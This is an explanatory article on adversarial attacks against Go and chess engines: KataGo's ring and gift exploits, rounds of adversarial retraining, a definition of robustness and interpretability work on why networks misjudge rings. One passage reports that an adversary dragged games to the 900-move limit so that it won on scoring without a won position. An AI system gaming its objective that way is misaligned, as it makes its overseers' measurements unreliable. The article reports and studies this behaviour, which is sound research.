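In the fifth game, AlphaGo seemed to blunder again. After moves 58 and 59, a group of its stones died. In *Game 5*, a commentary that DeepMind published, the Go professional Fan Hui found in the program's data that its win rate had barely changed. By move 68 the win rate was above 70%, and AlphaGo went on to win. A viewer who saw only the win rate would have seen about 70% here and also in the earlier game, shortly before AlphaGo collapsed.

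### KataGo at a million visits and more

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also tested it against KataGo at higher visit counts, with 50 games at each. The adversary won 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at each setting, the gap between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be.

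Win rates are an imperfect measure of how well KataGo evaluates positions. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the policy head alone, and those predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. A longer search may also make KataGo less likely to build rings, without improving its evaluation of the rings it does build.

The adversary lost nine of the 50 games in which KataGo searched a million visits per move. Pelrine found that in five of those nine it had already trapped the ring, then mistakenly let it escape. The team replayed these five positions and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy head. The adversary then found the winning move in all five, twice with only ten simulated visits. Together with its 41 wins, that makes at least 46 games in which KataGo reached a lost position, so a million visits per move protected KataGo in at most 8% of games.

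Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo's judgement directly. Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. Each was KataGo's last chance to win with best play, and he chose ones where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut. In these positions, KataGo ranked a losing move above the moves that saved the ring.

The team then gave KataGo more visits and recorded the move it ranked first. Some of these moves were inconclusive, typically threats that postpone the decision without changing it. The last column comes from a second set of six positions, in which the adversary could capture the ring within three moves.

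| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six three-move traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first row has zeros because the positions come from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. More search helped, but KataGo needed about 300 times the original search to solve eight of the ten positions. The improvement was also uneven. KataGo solved one position at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive move at 100,000, and solved it again at 250,000. It still fell into the last of the three-move traps at a million visits but avoided it at 2.5 million.

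Wang and colleagues tested harder positions from five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million visits per move. They gave KataGo a billion visits at its last chance to win in each game, and it chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that a billion visits is about a hundred times what engines use in typical computer tournaments, and they conclude that more search alone is unlikely to solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

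One reason is that the traps were deeper in these games. In Pelrine's sample of 25 wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.36 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In his second sample, of 25 wins at ten million visits, the average was 8.36 moves. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), though the spread within each sample was nearly three moves. The wins at ten million visits came from the fully trained adversary, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its later training against longer searches taught it to favour well-hidden traps.

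They consider a second explanation, that KataGo defends against the short traps at ten million visits, so only the long ones remain among its losses. They judge this effect small because the adversary still won about three-quarters of the games. But six of the 25 games in the first sample, or 24%, had a three-move trap, while no game in the second had one shorter than five moves. Without those six games, the first sample's mean is 7.4. Selection could therefore account for about half of the gap.

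### Plaskett's puzzle

The best-documented comparison of how different chess searches handle a wrong evaluation uses a single position by the Dutch chess composer Gijs van Breukelen. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. In the solution, White gives up a knight, promotes a pawn to a queen, loses the queen at once, and eventually checkmates with a bishop. A flaw in the original lets Black avoid checkmate, although White still wins. In a corrected version, White can force checkmate in 29 plies.

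Maharaj, Polson and Turk tested Stockfish 14 and a Leela network of the time on the puzzle in *Chess AI* (2022, first posted in 2021). On the original version, at a reported depth of 30 plies, Stockfish scored its top choice for White at −3.62 pawns and did not have the winning first move, a knight check on f6, among its top five. At depth 39 it ranked the check first, at +5.44. On the corrected version, Stockfish found the forced checkmate at depth 40, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions.

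Stockfish needed a nominal depth of 40 to find a checkmate at ply 29 because it searches moves it ranks low less deeply than the reported depth. It probably ranked the bishop check that gives up the knight near the bottom. This can happen even with very short combinations. Stockfish 17 needed a nominal depth of 25 to solve a checkmate in two moves composed by Ajedrecista, a TalkChess user.

Leela did not find the checkmate in the corrected version after 60 million positions. Its policy head gave the correct first move, a knight check, a probability of 7.4%, about half that of the move it ranked highest. But Leela evaluated all White's moves as losing, and put the chance of winning after the check at 4.9%, although White wins by force. The check got only 0.36% of the visits, while 92% went to a different knight move that Leela rated even lower. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this partly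 to the network's prediction of how long the game will last. When every move seems to lose, the search tends to favour the one predicted to make the game last longest.

After Maharaj and colleagues played the knight check for Leela, it found the checkmate within about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. With 0.36% of its visits going to the right move, Leela would have needed to search roughly 1.5 billion positions to spend 5.5 million on that move. Maharaj and colleagues estimate that they had already given Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, by the standards of computer tournaments. One composed puzzle is weak evidence about which engine's search is better in general.

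Repeating the analysis would not have exposed either error. The engines' results vary a little when they use several processor threads, so the team ran each test five times. The runs were nearly identical, and both engines had White losing. Stockfish's score for its preferred move at depth 30 had a standard deviation of 0.06 pawns, and Leela's had a standard deviation of 0.01.

Public tests of the puzzle seem to stop at Stockfish 14. In February 2020, a user reported in the TalkChess thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes* that an engine called Black Diamond had announced a forced checkmate after 15 minutes and 109 billion positions. More recently, Uski tried Stockfish 19 on other checkmate problems in *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, and it solved one in 15 seconds. But in that problem White has all sixteen pieces and pawns against a king and queen, so the engine's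 evaluation favours the winning side from the start.

### Longer searches that choose worse moves

Search can also replace a right move with a wrong one, as it did in a five-piece chess ending where Leela's policy head had chosen correctly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested for such cases in Go using endgame puzzles that a solver can work out exactly. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and a few small, separate fights remain. The solver computes each fight on its own, then combines the results. The hardest puzzles are 22 problems from a mathematical book on Go endgames, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

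A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of the 22 problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose and then fell. They conclude that even with this much search, KataGo picks a right move largely by chance in several of the puzzles. A much weaker network improved steadily but reached only about 60%. KataGo did better on easier positions, and from one set of them it kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of games with 500 visits per move.

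In one puzzle, KataGo began to prefer a winning move at about 1,600 visits. With more search, its estimate of that move fell again, and it switched to a losing one. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. There was no decisive capture for the search to find, because the result depended on half a point at the end of the game. Husna and Müller think that the network has not learned the relative values of moves in long corridors of empty points, and that it often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less.

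In another puzzle, the only winning move is K1. KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning. Its search switched between candidates until, after 25,600 visits, it settled on F11 and gave almost all further visits to that losing move.

However, those visits are not independent measurements, because the same value head evaluated every position, on lines that the same policy head proposed. As the search came to favour F11, it mostly evaluated positions after F11, so the new evaluations could do little to bring it back to K1. Husna and Müller's solver, which uses no neural network, identified K1 as the winning move.

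## Retraining engines on the positions they misjudge

Training gives almost no weight to positions that rarely occur, so the obvious way to fix a blind spot is to train on more of them. KataGo's developers have done this with cyclic groups since December 2022. The retrained networks stopped losing to the adversary that had exposed the weakness, but new adversaries beat them, mostly by capturing cyclic groups again.

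### KataGo's seeded games

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe KataGo's repair and then attack the repaired engine. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions resembling those in the adversary's games, and KataGo played both sides from there as usual. When the side attacking the ring finds the capture, the ring's owner loses the game, and training lowers the value head's estimate of the owner's chances in similar positions. The developers later added other arrangements that online Go players had found to fool KataGo, and the share of seeded games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

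Even eight seeded games in 10,000 can add substantially to the training on large rings, because Wu estimates that such rings are very rare in ordinary games, and in a seeded game the ring is at stake from the first move. KataGo needed several hundred million further training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply. The win rate stayed low after that, and the defended network that Tseng and colleagues tested never lost to that adversary.

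KataGo's developers had used this method before. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack team's website, the developers used hand-made positions to correct KataGo's play in the "flying dagger", a long, complicated opening sequence that engines used to misplay. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for several months on small-board games, including some from blind spots identified by hand. On 9 × 9 boards it is much stronger overall than KataGo's main networks.

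### New attacks on the repaired networks

An engine that no longer loses to one fixed opponent may still lose to an opponent that has trained against the repaired version. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, which had trained on seeded games for five months, and the adversary won 47% of games. Tseng and colleagues later attacked two newer networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, each with more than twice as much of this training. They used the same victim-play method and started from existing adversaries.

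| KataGo network | Visits per move | How the adversary wins | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | Original ring | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring around a fixed inner shape | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring around a fixed inner shape | 13% | 27% |
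| May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 9% | 56% |

Each adversary's compute share includes all the compute used to train the network it started from. The original adversary's share is lower here than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took more compute.

The adversary with the fixed inner shape trained for months against each new KataGo network as the developers released it, and ended up building almost the same small group inside the ring in every game. The team suspects that the seeded games had taught KataGo to handle most other arrangements, leaving the adversary fewer to exploit.

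In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the ring adversary and the gift adversary to the seeded games. This repair worked faster than the first. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

The team then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 V100 days against the May 2024 network, which is less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. The adversary learned to make KataGo build a bigger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The team stopped the run while the win rate was still rising, because training against longer searches had come to require a lot of compute. The adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained against that network.

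KataGo had therefore learned to defend against the rings it had trained on, and changing the ring's size or the group inside it was enough to bring the error back. People don't need to learn each variant separately, because in every ring attack in the study, the engine could save itself by first capturing the trapped group inside the ring. That group has few liberties and no way to resist, so an amateur can capture it nearly every time. Pelrine, who had beaten the unrepaired engines by hand, also reproduced several of the new attacks without computer help.

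The seeded games gave some protection. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost 56% of its games to the best new adversary. The unrepaired network had lost a larger share to the original adversary, even at ten million visits.

### The gift attack

The gift adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, to encourage it to find a different strategy. KataGo used 512 visits per move, well above the 64 at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman.

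The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

- KataGo has a single stone in a place where the adversary could capture it. For no good reason, KataGo plays a second stone next to it.
- The adversary plays one stone and captures both.
- KataGo now wants to capture that one stone. But this would put the board back to what it was before KataGo added its second stone, so the rule forbids it.
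- KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary has arranged for one of its own dead groups to depend on this spot, and it uses the extra move to bring the group back to life.

The forbidden recapture recreates the old board with the other player to move. Some rule sets count a position as repeated only if the same player is also to move, and under those rules KataGo could normally take the stone back. Positional superko is stricter and compares only the stones. KataGo had trained on that rule, and its network receives an input that marks moves superko forbids. But that input covers only the current position, and here the ban takes effect two moves later. Even without superko, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving away the stones.

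In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study, Wu calls this a blind spot only two or three moves deep, shared by the policy and value heads. In nearly every position, he writes, the choice of superko rule doesn't affect who is winning, and the network's predictions did not change when he changed that rule in its input. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where they are harmless because the moves come in a different order.

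The engine could be wrong about the rule even though the rule was in the input of every training position. The rule almost never affected a result, so training did little to make the output depend on it. Similarly, KataGo lost to the pass attack under rules it had trained on.

The trap is so short that more search easily corrects the error, and the gift adversary does much worse against long searches than the ring adversaries do. It also beat the December 2023 network far more often than it beat neighbouring versions. Wu thinks the adversary is more likely to have learned that network's quirks than to have found a weakness that only recent KataGo networks had, because older networks also misjudged the positions when he checked them.

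The adversary needed some supervision to find the attack. At one stage it used long ko fights to drag out 59% of its games to the 900-move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board, so it could win without having a won position. The team began counting such games as losses, which cut their share to 22%, and later counted them as worse than an ordinary loss, after which they disappeared.

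### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers add positions to its training data after somebody has found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by training KataGo and an adversary in turn, starting with the original version of each. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo.

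During the defence half of a round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The team chose this mixture after trying several. KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when less than about 80% of the training data came from self-play, and it learned the defence slowly when more than 95% did.

KataGo quickly learned to beat a known adversary. Each new version won over 95% of its games at 256 visits per move against the adversary it had just trained on. KataGo seldom won every game, although the adversary plays badly by ordinary standards, and it still lost many games at 16 visits. Its final version also beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Training the nine defences took 282 V100 days in total, and training the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

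The team then tested the final version of KataGo against the last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, and against two others that had not been part of the rounds.

| Adversary | Share of the defended engine's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary of the nine rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New adversary, bamboo joints | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
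| New adversary, opens by passing | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three win by capturing rings. The adversary from the last round makes KataGo build a square of stones around a tiny diamond. The adversary in the second row uses the bamboo joint, a normally strong shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. An opponent cannot cut the pairs apart, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other. This adversary lets KataGo join a large ring with bamboo joints and then surrounds it. When the adversary threatens one of the joints, KataGo connects it, filling its own last spare liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move. It could instead have captured one of the many adversary stones with a single liberty left.

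The result in the third row depends partly on a KataGo setting. This adversary passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, KataGo could win immediately on komi by passing too, but an option that discourages early passing stops KataGo from doing so. With the option turned off, the attack no longer works as Black, although the team thinks the adversary would then have learned some other ring attack.

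A failed attack is weak evidence that an engine is safe. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against KataGo once it searched 16 visits or more, so researchers who stopped there might have reported that the engine was robust. But the last adversary also beat the KataGo versions from those rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably settled on a poor strategy, and two of them had trained only briefly.

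Whether these repairs increase the compute an attack needs depends on where the attacker starts and how long the engine searches. The bamboo-joint adversary started from the same early network as the gift adversary. After 500 V100 days it was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, a rate it reached with less training than the original adversary needed against the unrepaired KataGo. But after 1,401 V100 days it had stopped improving and still won only 4% at 4,096 visits, far below the original adversary's rate against the unrepaired engine. An attacker who already has a strong ring adversary can adapt it with much less compute. Adapting one to attack the May 2024 network took 293 V100 days.

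The defended network was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the final defended version, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Some of that gap may exist because the team turned off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the software simple. Tseng and colleagues say they accept a larger loss of average strength than KataGo's developer would.

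The training ran for only nine rounds, and some of the adversaries were weak. The attackers in rounds five to eight never trained against a KataGo searching more than 64 visits per move. All nine rounds together used about 13% as much compute as had gone into the May 2024 network, so a large project could run many more. Tseng and colleagues think training on enough different attacks might produce a fully robust engine, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. The obstacle is the compute needed to find new attacks, and they suggest looking for more efficient ways to find them. They also suggest, but did not test, training against a population of different players or updating the engine while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

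### When an engine counts as robust

Requiring an engine never to lose would be useless, because no engine can win every game and a loss to a better player does not reveal a blind spot.

Tseng and colleagues' main definition of robustness compares the engine with a person of ordinary skill at Go. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses moments at which to hand the engine's next decisions to that person, who has no hindsight or other help. The engine is not human-robust if there are moments at which the person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better, which in Go means winning a game that the engine would lose. The definition applies to a particular set of opponents, here those that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of compute and access to the engine's network.

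People need the observer because they would not know when to step in. KataGo plays better than they do at almost every move, so a person who took over at random would make things worse. When the observer chooses the moment, the right move only has to be obvious to an ordinary player looking at that position.

The word "intentionally" excludes luck. Some beginners waste a move capturing stones that their opponent can no longer save, and that move can happen to defeat an attack. They lose this protection once they learn that the capture was unnecessary. Unnecessary defensive moves seem to have protected the very early KataGo network from the original adversary in the same way.

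None of the defended engines passes this test. An amateur can capture the group inside the ring, decline to offer the two stones, or avoid filling a group's last liberty. The test covers an engine's moves, not its evaluations, so a chess engine that evaluates a drawn fortress as a win could still pass, as long as the error never leads it to play a move that an ordinary player would improve on.

Two further measures of robustness are how much training compute an attacker needs and how quickly extra search raises the engine's win rate. A trivial upper limit on the attacker's compute is the amount used to train the engine, because a copy of the engine wins half its games against the original. An adversary that wins most games with 5% or 10% of that compute has therefore found a way to win that takes much less compute than learning to play well. Against the strongest adversaries, the defended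 engines needed more extra search to reach a given win rate than they needed against a fixed-strength copy of themselves.

### Changing the network

KataGo's networks, like those of the other Go engines that misjudge rings, use convolution. Each convolutional layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of a large ring reaches a given stone only after many layers. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can combine information from the whole board in a single layer. If the convolutional design caused the weakness, an engine with a transformer should not have it.

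Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer to play Go from scratch, by self-play, using 563 V100 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at a top-human level with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary had not trained against it but won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits per move. After further training against the transformer, a version of that adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudges rings on 11 × 11 boards, which are smaller than any board on which the original adversary beat KataGo.

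The adversary's training used 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's, so it might have won simply by playing better Go. But most of that compute went into training the original adversary, and the further training took about 409 V100 days, less than the transformer's own training. The adversary also won by capturing rings, and Pelrine did the same by hand. So a transformer can have the weakness too, though a much deeper one might not.

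Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a better result for a mixture of the two designs. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 9 × 9 boards, a pure transformer played worse than a pure convolutional network with the same number of blocks, and the best mixture beat both. For the full board, they compared a mixed network with a purely convolutional one. Both had ten blocks and were trained on a million games between strong human players instead of by self-play.

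The networks were tested on rings from 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo. Both networks predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to +1. The mean squared error on the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one.

On that scale, a network that answered 0, meaning "don't know", for every stone would have an error of exactly 1. The size of the figures suggests that they cover the stones of the rings. If so, the convolutional network did much worse than that baseline and must have been confidently wrong about most of those stones. The mixed network's average error is about 1, which could result from being right about three rings in four and confidently wrong about the fourth. That pattern fits the games that Ju and colleagues then had it play.

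In those games, both networks took over from positions where the ring already existed. They played the original adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

ResTNet's result doesn't contradict the transformer result. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary, losing 2.5% of its games, until they trained an adversary to beat it. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, so it is unknown how ResTNet would fare against one. The transformer's 2.5% loss rate and ResTNet's 23.9% are not comparable, because the transformer's games started from an empty board and ResTNet's from a finished ring. In games that start from a finished ring, the mixed design reduces the error by about two-thirds, but ResTNet still loses about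 one game in four to an opponent that novices beat. It is also unknown whether the improvement would hold in a network of KataGo's size and strength.

### Steering self-play towards misjudged positions

Seeding requires someone to find the misjudged positions first. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a change to the search that would make a chess engine run into such positions during ordinary self-play.

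A normal search updates its evaluation of both players' moves as it explores further. Joshi changes this for the opponent. In each position where the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a small number of visits, say five, then freezes the share of visits each reply has received and picks all later replies at random in those proportions. The engine's own moves still get the full search, say 1,000 visits. The engine therefore plans against an opponent who searches only five visits deep into each decision, and it prefers moves that such an opponent would handle badly. The adversaries that beat KataGo search in a similar way, with replies drawn from KataGo's policy head.

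In self-play the engine is its own opponent, so it steers towards positions that its own quick evaluation gets wrong. In one training game that Joshi describes, White is to move in a balanced position. An ordinary search would move a rook to d1, but the modified search pushes a pawn to d6. The network's raw evaluation of the resulting position is 0.004, or about even, on a scale where +1 is a win for White and −1 a win for Black. A longer search gives −0.82, which is close to lost for White. One move later the raw evaluation has dropped only to −0.34.

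An ordinary engine would detect the danger in its search and avoid the pawn move. The resulting position would then never appear in its training games, and the network would never learn that the position is bad. The new search lets the engine play out the mistake, and the result becomes a training label.

An evaluation of 0.004 is a large error but not a confident one, since it predicts an even game. The −0.82 comes from the engine's own search and is not a proven result. More importantly, the method finds positions that a short search misjudges and a longer one corrects. Many tactical mistakes fit that pattern, but errors about rings and fortresses can survive searches far longer than 1,000 visits, so the method could miss them.

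Joshi reports that the new search can vary self-play games with less loss of quality than the usual method, which picks moves partly at random. In a 100-game match between two versions of Leela, both with settings that produce equally varied results, the one using the new search won 37 games, lost 17 and drew 46. That is a lead of about 70 Elo points, though from a single short match. Joshi did not train a network on games played with the new search, or test his suggestion that such games could make engines less vulnerable to adversaries.

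### KataGo's networks since 2024

The strongest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month KataGo also began releasing larger networks, with 28 blocks instead of 18, which were already stronger. The team left them out because their modified copy of KataGo could not run them without more work. No published attack seems to have targeted these or any later networks, so the win rates above are for engines at least two years old.

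KataGo's release notes from April 2025 through *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list no change aimed at rings. This is weak evidence about the networks, since the seeded games are part of the training run and not of the program that users download.

Two of the changes do apply to other errors. In April 2025, the developers turned on a setting that makes the search examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, the choice that the pass attack exploited. In October 2025, they added an optional cache for people who analyse games with the engine. Without it, a user can step forward through a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, then step back and see the old mistake again. With the cache on, the search is far more likely to find the move from the earlier position as well. The cache doesn't change the network, but it helps a user who already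 suspects that something is wrong and knows where to look.

The largest change, a move to transformer networks, came later in 2026. KataGo's May 2026 release had only experimental code for training transformers, and its playing program could not yet run them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announces that KataGo has since released transformer networks and that the site now uses the strongest one. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" at the same amount of search, but gives no figures and does not mention rings.

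These networks presumably learn from KataGo's own games, including the seeded ones. If so, they combine a transformer with training on rings, two remedies that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. A test would be easy to start because the adversaries from 2023 and 2024 already exist. At first, however, running them would show only whether KataGo has learned the old rings, and the attacks on the 2023 and 2024 networks succeeded only after further training against each network.

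## Why the networks are wrong and how far each explanation reaches

Retraining taught KataGo to defend the rings that appeared in its training games, but it still lost when a ring was a different size or had a different group inside. The network had learned particular shapes rather than a general way to judge a ring.

There are four main explanations. The network may add up a group's liberties or eyes by a method that fails when the group forms a closed loop. Its training may have included too few of these loops. Self-play may have hidden the error because both sides shared it. Or convolutional networks may be poor at patterns that span the whole board.

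Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they differ in how far they apply outside Go. A bad method for counting around a group of stones is a problem for Go engines, while a shortage of training examples could cause similar errors in any evaluator that learns from data.

### Counting round a ring

The counting explanation comes from Wu, KataGo's author. Convolution links only neighbouring points, so information about a large group has to travel from stone to stone. In Wang and colleagues' summary of the hypothesis, the network cannot tell when information travelling round a ring has returned to a point it already passed, so it counts each liberty several times and rates the ring as very safe.

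A small ring shows how this could happen. Sixteen black stones form the border of a 5 × 5 square. Eight white stones fill the space inside, except for one empty point next to the middle stone of the top side. White also surrounds the ring from outside, leaving one empty point next to the middle stone of the bottom side. The ring has two liberties, so White can capture it in two moves. Black can save it by playing on the empty point inside, which captures the eight white stones.

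Suppose the network counts liberties in rounds. In each round, every black stone adds its own liberties to the total it received from its anticlockwise neighbour in the previous round, then passes the sum to its clockwise neighbour. Totals travel anticlockwise in the same way. The estimate at each stone is its own liberties plus the two totals that reach it.

The middle stone of the right-hand side is four stones from each liberty, so after four rounds the counts from both liberties have reached it and its estimate is 2, which is correct. But each count also travels the long way round, a distance of 12 stones, and both then keep circling and reach the stone again. If the top-left corner stone is white, the loop is broken, so the counts stop at its two ends and none arrives twice.

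| Rounds | Estimate, closed ring | Estimate, white stone at one corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 28 | 8 | 2 |

A real network is deep enough for this many rounds. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023), a study of the open-source engine Leela Zero, notes that each block of layers can carry information two points across the board. Twenty-eight rounds would therefore take 14 of Leela Zero's 40 blocks.

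To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones each total already includes. Wu argues that this would take more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and hardly ever affect a result in training. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes are extremely common.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is that KataGo's evaluation changes sharply when altering a stone or two breaks the ring. Wu saw the same change in positions he edited so that the ring was cut but the inner group stayed surrounded. The result was the same whether the ring's liberties lay mostly outside it or next to the inner group.

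The network may instead be miscounting eyes. KataGo already receives liberty counts as an input from separate code, added to fix earlier failures to see that a very large group was about to be captured. In the discussion under Du's study, Wu says his experiments point to the same error with eyes, and he recommends looking for it there. If a network carries a partial eye around the ring and counts it again, the group seems to have two eyes. Groups with two eyes survive in nearly all training games, whatever surrounds them, so the network would rate the ring as certainly alive. An inflated liberty count would have a less consistent effect, since a group with many liberties can still die. Miscounted eyes would therefore also explain why KataGo is so confident.

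Wu has said he is over 70% confident in the general idea. The idea is based on how the network's outputs respond to changes in the position. Du leaves open whether anyone can find a counting mechanism inside the network that explains the attack.

Some cases fit this explanation less well. KataGo also misjudges some rings that are one stone short of closing, even though a strict stone-to-stone count would stop at the gap. Perhaps the network treats a gap that Black can easily fill as already joined. Before the original adversary discovered rings, it was capturing large groups that mostly weren't rings. A transformer also misjudged rings.

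If Wu is right, this particular error would be mostly limited to Go, since few other games require counting along a chain of touching pieces. Only the general pattern, in which a network learns a shortcut that works on almost every training position, would carry over.

### Ladders and the limits of convolution

Ladders, another long-range pattern, gave Go engines trouble before rings did. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a stone, the defender extends it by one point, and the attacker threatens again. This repeats in a zigzag diagonally across the board, with only one sensible move for each player at every step. If the ladder runs into the edge or the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole chain. If it runs into one of the defender's own stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes and the attacker is usually left in a disastrous position. A ladder can run for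 dozens of moves, so its result can depend on stones on the far side of the board.

Beginners learn to read ladders, but many kinds of engines misread them. According to Wang and colleagues, this happens most often early in training and with little search, but it still occurs with thousands of playouts per move. KataGo avoids the problem with a hand-written ladder reader, whose answer goes into the network as an extra input. This approach works only for weaknesses that people already know about and can write a program to solve.

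Ju and colleagues used ladders to compare their convolutional network with their mixed design, which adds transformer layers. They collected 1,655,000 ladders from human games, half of them successful escapes, and trained a small extra output on each network to predict whether the defender gets away. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so the extra output could succeed only if the network had already learned something about ladders. On 166,500 further ladders, the convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the mixed one 80%. Always answering "escape" would score 50%. The test counts unsure answers as wrong, so the scores don't distinguish confident errors from uncertain predictions.

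Convolution makes ladders harder to learn, but not impossible. Du tested Leela Zero, which receives no ladder input, on 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The policy head typically gave continuing the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du then traced where this difference comes from. Each of the network's layers (Du's term for a block) outputs 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 map with one number for every point on the board. Du ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of these numbers with those computed on the board with one. Replacing a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full drop in the move's log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. In one example, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach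 the ladder, and the network's judgement forms about as soon as that information arrives.

A convolutional network has no built-in knowledge that a rotated board is the same position. Using simple ladders that each ran in one direction, Du found that Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run. If KataGo learns about rings in a similarly piecemeal way, that would help explain why training on some rings helped so little with others.

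Distance alone does not explain the ring error. A network with forty blocks can carry information across 80 points, more than the 72 stones in the longest simple ring, which runs along the edge of the board. KataGo's network also has layers that pool information from the whole board. A convolutional design probably makes ring errors more likely, and if so, other convolutional networks would have similar trouble whenever the answer depends on distant parts of the input. Changing the design reduced the error but did not remove it.

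### Two channels in KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo to find where the ring error appears. They took a position with a ring and broke the ring with as small a change as possible, either recolouring one stone or two adjacent ones or moving one stone by one intersection. Live groups stayed alive, the best moves stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point.

They made three such pairs. The ring was doomed in two of them, one built by hand and one taken from a game that a team member played against KataGo. It was safe in the third, which came from a game against the adversary. They ran every position through the network without search and compared the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on.

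In the pair from the team member's game, the activations at layer 25 were fairly similar whether or not the ring was closed. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the entire board. The two clearest, which the team labels M4 and K15, stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the pair where the ring was safe.

The team gave the closed ring to both the network that the adversary had beaten and a later version of KataGo trained on ring positions. Channels M4 and K15 differed between the two networks in much the same way as when the ring was broken. As a check, the team altered a position whose ring was already broken, and neither channel behaved unusually.

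The two channels are therefore linked to the ring error, but the comparison does not show that they cause it. When the team compared nine versions of the network, training on rings made little difference up to about layer 11 but a pronounced difference from around layers 21 and 22. The error probably starts before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues say the channels there may not be its root cause.

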